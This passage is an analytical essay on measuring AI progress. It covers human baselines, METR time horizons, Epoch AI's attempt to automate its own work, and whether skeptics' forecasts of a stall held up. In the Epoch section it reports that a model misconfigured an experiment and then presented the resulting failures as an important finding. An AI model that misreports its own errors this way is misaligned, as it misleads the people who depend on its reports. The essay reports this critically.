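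Overlap between errors also matters when many copies of a model do the same job. Suppose each of 1,000 accountants has an independent 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule. About ten of them will misread it. If 1,000 copies of a model give identical answers, and the model has the same 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 1% chance that every copy gets it wrong and a 99% chance that none do. The average number of errors is ten in both cases, but the model's errors could affect every client at once. Developers who find the error can correct every copy, but the accountants need to be told one by one.

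Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. People's errors overlap too, as the false memories of "sleep" show, so models and people differ in how much their errors overlap, not in whether they do.

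Human errors are often easier to foresee than model errors. Employers know that tired people get careless and that beginners need supervision, so they arrange their checks accordingly. A supervisor may reasonably assume that a person who can do a hard task can also do an easy one, but METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) argues that the gaps in Anthropic's latest model are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. These gaps may be rarer than the old ones but still harder to plan around.

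### How a human baseline can mislead

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task, and it depends heavily on which people the researchers choose. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of games and GPT-6 Astra won 17% at the hardest setting of the strategy video game Slay the Spire, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The same models might look superhuman if they were compared with casual players.

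The label "expert level" can also mislead. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* adds human baselines to the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model at the "Domain Expert" level is at least as accurate as experts on a specific set of closed-ended questions. The lab cautions that this doesn't mean models exceed experts in every respect, since the scale leaves out much of the messiness of real work.

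Pay also affects the results. A tester paid for each completed task has a reason to abandon a difficult one and start another, while someone paid by the hour has less reason to hurry. Tools matter too, because a programmer without a search engine or a familiar editor may lose time for reasons unrelated to skill.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count people who fail. Leaving them out tends to make models look worse. It makes the ARC-AGI-3 reference harder to match and probably shortens METR's time horizons.

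### METR's expert timings

METR's horizons express a model's ability in human working time, so any error in the human times also affects the models' horizons. METR says it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible.

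For most tasks, METR sets the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR thinks its task times are probably too long, because its testers lack the context that regular employees have. But leaving out failed attempts makes the times shorter. Suppose ten people try a task, four finish in about three hours, and six give up after five. METR's method counts this as a three-hour task, though the six failures suggest that a typical professional would need much longer. A November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47% but barely changes the doubling time. An increase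 of that size would raise GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to roughly three hours.

ErnestScribbler also allowed for the uncertainty in task times based on only a few attempts, or on estimates where nobody succeeded. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the longest tasks would take a typical expert longer than the recorded times suggest, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

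Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship between the two from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had described it as fairly unlikely that separating AI difficulty from human time would move the estimates outside their existing confidence intervals. Those intervals are wide, so the two papers' conclusions could be compatible.

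The problem gets worse as models improve. Newsroom America reports that the human completion times for the much longer tasks in METR's November update are estimates. Measuring them would be expensive, because paying five people $100 an hour to each attempt a 40-hour task would cost $20,000, and some of them might fail.

### Matching the human success rate

A 50% horizon uses the same success rate for every task length, even if people succeed less often on long tasks. One proposed alternative is the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By this measure, GPT-5's horizon was about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon.

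The calculation fits one curve to the model's results and another to people's. If the model's 50% horizon is h and its success falls off at a rate β, and the corresponding numbers for people are H and b, the curves cross at the task length

t = exp[(β ln h − b ln H)/(β − b)]

If the two curves fall off at nearly the same rate, the denominator β − b is close to zero, and a tiny change in β or b moves the crossing point a long way. The table shows this for an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.8, compared with people whose 50% horizon is 1.5 hours.

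| Rate at which people's success falls off (b) | Horizon at the human success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 hours |
| 0.7 | 15 hours |
| 0.79 | about 15 billion hours |

Real data produced a result similar to the last row. The method gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, which is not a realistic estimate. If better-motivated people had succeeded about twice as often on the longest tasks, the estimate would have been 36 minutes.

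Comparing AI with people is still sensible, since it would be odd to expect AI to reach a success rate that people can't. But METR's human success rates are a poor standard for professional work, because they come from people with little context and perhaps too little reason to persist. Extrapolated to month-long tasks, the human curve implies a success rate of about 3%, and companies would probably not assign such projects if their staff failed that often.

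### Epoch AI's test on its own work

*How close is AI to taking my job* describes Epoch AI's first attempt to compare models with its employees more directly. The researcher Anson Ho gave agents some of his regular tasks and judged the results himself. The agents failed every task.

The organization tried the idea again on a larger scale in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart write that six models each got 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

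Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items in the scoring rubric on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Every piece of work the models submitted would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

Some of the errors were serious. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

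The models have since improved. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none met the standard for employees.

It is uncertain whether employees would meet every item in the rubric on one attempt. Hong and colleagues describe the rubric as the standard they expect of human work, but their October summary gives no scores for people, and one designer's chart is an illustration rather than a baseline. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items and a good employee has an independent 97% chance of meeting each. The employee would average 97% but meet all 20 items only 54% of the time (0.97^20). A colleague would normally point out the omission and the employee would fix it, but the models had no chance to make such corrections.

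Employees would probably still score far above 65%, so models likely did fall short, though the missing scores make it hard to tell by how much. There is also some evidence that the standard is attainable. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do also keeps the average score down, so a future score of 65% might represent more capable models than this score did.

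OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) supplies the missing human baseline by having experts compare a model's work with a human professional's, so flaws in the professional's work count too. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and are based on real work products. But a model could win with work that an employer would reject, if the human's work was even worse. Epoch could combine the two approaches by giving employees the same tasks, allowing them one attempt, and having a grader who doesn't know which work is which apply the rubric to both.

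## Does persistence support the forecasts that progress would stall?

A persistent weakness is only slight evidence that progress will stall, because weaknesses often persist in technologies that keep improving. On one broad measure, AI progress nearly stopped for about a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It then sped up, even though several weaknesses that skeptics had named remained.

### From a weakness to a stall

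The skeptics rarely spelled out how a weakness would lead to a stall. The argument would have to go something like this:

1. Models have a certain weakness.
2. Scaling will not remove it.
3. Progress depends on removing it.
4. Therefore, progress will stall.

The persistence of a weakness despite scaling doesn't by itself show that progress will stall, because something other than scaling might remove it. That conclusion also requires the premise that nobody will find another remedy within the forecast period.

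Finding the same weakness in a later model is some evidence that scaling doesn't remove it, provided that the later model is much larger and fails as often as the earlier one. Hallucination doesn't meet that condition, since its rate has fallen. Persistence alone doesn't show whether progress depends on removing the weakness. To show that it does, a skeptic would have to point to something that models have stopped getting better at because of the weakness.

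A weakness that persists can even count against the forecast that progress would stall. If it remains for five years while models get much better at mathematics, then progress in mathematics evidently didn't depend on removing it. The clearest case is KataGo, which got stronger on average while amateurs could still beat it. Each further year in which models improve despite a weakness makes the stall forecast look less plausible, even though it supports the skeptics' diagnosis of the weakness.

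Some weaknesses are more likely than others to hold up progress. Agents can't take over month-long projects unless they become more reliable on long tasks, so if they never do, one important kind of progress would stop. But a model can prove theorems even if altered images still fool it. Models' need for large amounts of training data matters little while text is plentiful, but it could matter a great deal once text runs out.

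### How much persistence should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how far the news that a weakness has persisted should move a forecaster. Let s be the probability of a stall before the news, a the probability that the weakness persists if progress stalls, and b the probability that it persists if progress continues. The probability of a stall after the news is

sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose someone in 2022 gave a 30% chance that progress would stall within five years. If it did stall, the weakness would almost certainly still be there, so a is 0.95. If it didn't, developers might fix the weakness or might improve other things instead, so b is perhaps 0.7. Seeing the weakness persist would then raise the probability of a stall from 30% to 0.285/(0.285 + 0.49), or about 37%.

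The inputs are invented. For persistence to raise the probability from 30% to 80%, the forecaster would need to set b at about 0.1, which means believing that continued progress would remove the weakness nine times out of ten. That is close to assuming that progress depends on removing the weakness, which is the premise that needs evidence.

The forecaster would learn much more if the weakness disappeared. With the original numbers, the chance of a stall would then fall from 30% to about 7%.

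A skeptic could reply that six weaknesses persisted, not just one. If these were independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the one in the example, together they would raise the 30% to about 73%. But Marcus traced several of his ten concerns to a single problem, poor extrapolation. If he was right, when one weakness persists the others are likely to persist too, so all six are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

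Flat scores over several generations of models would be much better evidence of a stall. Suppose they have an 80% chance of occurring if progress has stalled and a 5% chance if it hasn't. Observing them would then raise a 30% probability of a stall to 87%. The tests would need room for improvement, since scores also go flat when models already answer nearly everything correctly.

The remaining failures would also be informative if they all came from the same weakness even after developers spent far more on training. The first ARC puzzles came close to meeting this condition between 2020 and 2024, when language models grew enormously but their scores on the puzzles barely improved. Progress on this one kind of task did stall, until developers trained models to reason.

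### Whether progress stalled

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is probably the best single record of overall progress. Its units are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

The table shows the highest score at selected dates, using data from Epoch AI and, for the last row, from the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The last column gives the average rise per year since the previous row.

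| Date | Record holder | Score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 22 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 11 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 27 |

The rates depend heavily on the dates chosen, and the early scores are imprecise. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, so the true gain in the first year could have been several points or nothing. Still, someone who looked at the record in April 2024 had a decent case for a slowdown. A flat year could also have happened without a stall, because companies were still catching up with GPT-4 and new generations take time. If a flat year has an 80% chance of happening during a stall and a 30% chance otherwise, seeing one would have raised the probability of a stall from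 30% to 53%.

Progress did not stall over the next two and a half years. Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Extending that trend to mid-November 2026 gives about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score is at the top of that range, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this score is only one data point. Epoch AI also changed its scoring method around then, but the change moved strong models' scores by only about one point on average.

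People can feel that progress has stalled when it hasn't. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described an AI backlash in August 2025 that seemed to vindicate Marcus. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company "totally screwed up" GPT-5's release, and an MIT survey had reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. But GPT-5's score was almost exactly on the trend line, which was at 150.1 on the day the model came out. The line is partly fitted to that score, so this isn't an independent check. Even so, the disappointment seems to have come from what people expected of a model named GPT-5.

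The acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI examined four measures and found faster progress on three, all weighted toward mathematics and programming. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, kept rising at a steady rate. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have probably not trained for. Even this measure shows no stall, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

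Progress has been most dramatic in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was under one a year and the best year had four. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

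OpenAI's release of October 2026 gives some idea of how often the models fail, which a count of successes can't show. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372 (9%). The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took about as much computing as an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets in three hours, so the model didn't need a huge search for each one.

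A 9% success rate on problems that had defeated specialists is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method had no room left to improve by 2022, or by 2024.

### The forecasts with dates

Marcus's essay of March 2022 suggested that deep learning might already be nearing diminishing returns. It gave no date or measure, but progress over the following year counted against it. GPT-4 scored about 13 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in June 2023. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from scaling. The essay looked better in March 2024, when the highest score on the index had risen by less than a point in a year. Marcus reviewed the essay that month and listed Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis, LeCun and Altman as people who had recognized that a plateau might be coming.

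That same month, Marcus posted predictions for the end of 2024. He expected seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars, no robust solution to hallucination, and no massive advance, with GPT-5 either missing or disappointing. Much of this happened, and GPT-5 did not come out that year. But OpenAI's o1 did, and it raised the record by 16 points over its March level, most of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Marcus was right about GPT-5 but missed the advance its name stood for, which came with o1 instead. Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming a measure beforehand.

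After his book *Taming Silicon Valley* came out in September 2024, Marcus told Hoffmann in an interview that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". The record has since risen by more than 35 points.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has been more careful about dates. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of predictions that he has scored every year since. He predicted that the popular press would start running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, and that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He later decided that large language models were that thing, which is a generous reading because they are a form of deep learning. Both predictions concern what people would say or work on, so neither gives a level of performance that AI would fail to reach.

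LeCun's forecast that sensible people would abandon auto-regressive models is also about fashion, and it doesn't fall due until 2028.

In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a public bet on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. To break even on average, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000), while Marcus needs only about 9%. The bet is therefore strong evidence that Brundage was confident, but Marcus could reasonably have accepted it even if he thought he would probably lose.

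Models now routinely do one of the tasks, converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Two others require books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays good enough for an Oscar. If the judges reject both, Brundage has to win all the remaining eight, including writing biographies and legal briefs without hallucinations. Marcus could then win the bet because of a few invented court cases, even if progress hadn't stalled. The bet is therefore a good test of his diagnoses but not of whether progress has stalled.

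### "We meant scaling, not AI"

The skeptics' most natural reply is that they forecast the limits of one method, not a halt in progress. This is mostly accurate for Chollet and LeCun, but it fits some of Marcus's texts better than others. In a February 2025 essay for Fortune, Marcus argued that the "pure scaling" of data and computing power might be hitting a wall, and recalled how LeCun and Altman had mocked his original claim, made in a 2022 essay. LeCun had replied at the time that AI was not hitting a wall. Since LeCun has his own doubts about language models, he evidently read the 2022 essay as a forecast about AI in general.

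If language models without reasoning training had improved as fast as those with it, that would have counted against a claim about pure scaling. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, less than half as fast. Extending that trend to November 2026 gives a score of roughly 146, compared with the actual 174.

But six points a year is still progress, and progress doesn't appear to have stalled at the end of the period either. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score without reasoning training rose by 7.6 points, or 11 a year. During this time, Marcus and several people in the industry thought that pure scaling was reaching its limits. Developers were also improving their data and training methods, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from size alone.

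That difficulty also makes the claim hard to refute. Whenever companies train a bigger model, they also change other things, so a skeptic can always credit a success to those changes. The claim would be easier to test if skeptics said in advance which changes count as scaling.

A related reply is that progress did slow, but new methods ended the slowdown. The timing gives this some support, since the index was flat before reasoning models arrived with o1 in September 2024 and rose quickly afterward. However, an earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change of pace in April 2024, five months before o1. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up in October of that year. Several things changed in those months, including how much computing power models used to answer a question, and nobody has separated their effects.

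Even if the reply is right, a skeptic who makes it abandons the original forecast. "Progress will stall unless someone finds a new method" rules out very little, because thousands of researchers are looking for new methods. To turn it into a forecast, a skeptic has to say how long the search will take. For comparison, o1 came out 18 months after GPT-4.

### Benchmarks and useful work

Skeptics can also accept that test scores have risen but deny that the gains matter much. Hong and colleagues call this mismatch a "productivity paradox" and give three reasons for it. Benchmark designers tend to compare models with earlier models instead of with people, and they choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests.

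The evidence for a gap is strong. Hong found that even the two models at the top of the capabilities index fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The Remote Labor Index shows a similar result for freelance jobs such as architecture, animation and audio editing. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects.

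Agents have still become better at useful work, even though their performance there lags behind their test scores. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than sixfold, from 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 to 15.8%. It should have stayed flat if the gains existed only on benchmarks. Better software around the models contributed to the rise. The best agent still fails 84.2% of the time, down from 97.5%, so a client who tries it on one project may well notice no improvement.

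Mathematics raises a similar issue, since few people will ever use a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the results that OpenAI released that October. He rejects immediate usefulness as a measure of progress, because people have usually found uses for new mathematical ideas once they understood them. A skeptic who said in 2022 that AI would produce nothing useful could still point to the lack of applications, but one who said that networks couldn't go beyond their training data was predicting that these proofs would not exist.

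### A stall for lack of money

Marcus's most recent essays emphasize finance. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on November 13, Marcus (2026) argues that AI companies all use similar techniques and data, so none can keep a lead. He argues that competition then pushes prices down while training gets more expensive, and profits don't come. He thinks unreliability makes this worse, because customers see too little return. He allows that the models may be improving but doubts they are improving fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

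The economic argument that a persistent weakness could stall progress is stronger than the argument about capabilities. A model that hallucinates can still get better at mathematics, but if its errors keep customers from paying, investors may eventually stop funding larger models. Progress would then slow even if there were no technical barrier to it.

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a financial "dud". He got some things right, including the price wars and the lack of a lasting leader. He admits that inflated valuations "persisted a *lot* longer than I expected", and says he could never tell when investors would change their minds. Because the forecast had no date, no run of good years could have refuted it, and any sharp fall in share prices looks like confirmation. He cites several such falls, among them a 29% drop in Nvidia's shares over six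 months.

A few days later, on November 16, Marcus (2026) came closer to a testable prediction. In *Game over, man?*, he wrote that the bubble appeared to have popped and that Anthropic's share sale, planned for that Thursday, "won't be easy", but he left open whether enough buyers would turn up. The company raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*, reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day. These results don't support the claim that the money had run out, although one day of trading can't show that the price is justified. The valuation was also below the $2 trillion that Anthropic had reportedly hoped for and matched what Marcus had said it would be lucky to get.

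A crash wouldn't necessarily stop the technology either. Internet companies lost most of their market value after 2000, but internet use kept growing. AI may be more vulnerable because each new generation of models costs so much to train. Marcus cites a reported cost of $10 billion for developing the Claude 5.5 family.

The skeptics now hold quite different views of progress. Chollet has brought forward his forecast for general intelligence, while LeCun still thinks that human-level AI needs a different approach. In September, Marcus (2026) called for a public boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, on the grounds that the leading companies are doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent. He doesn't worry much about extinction, and an unreliable technology can do harm, but his call makes most sense if he doesn't expect the industry to stop on its own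 soon.

If a shortage of money does cause a stall, it should appear in the construction of computing capacity before it appears in test scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown since then aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.
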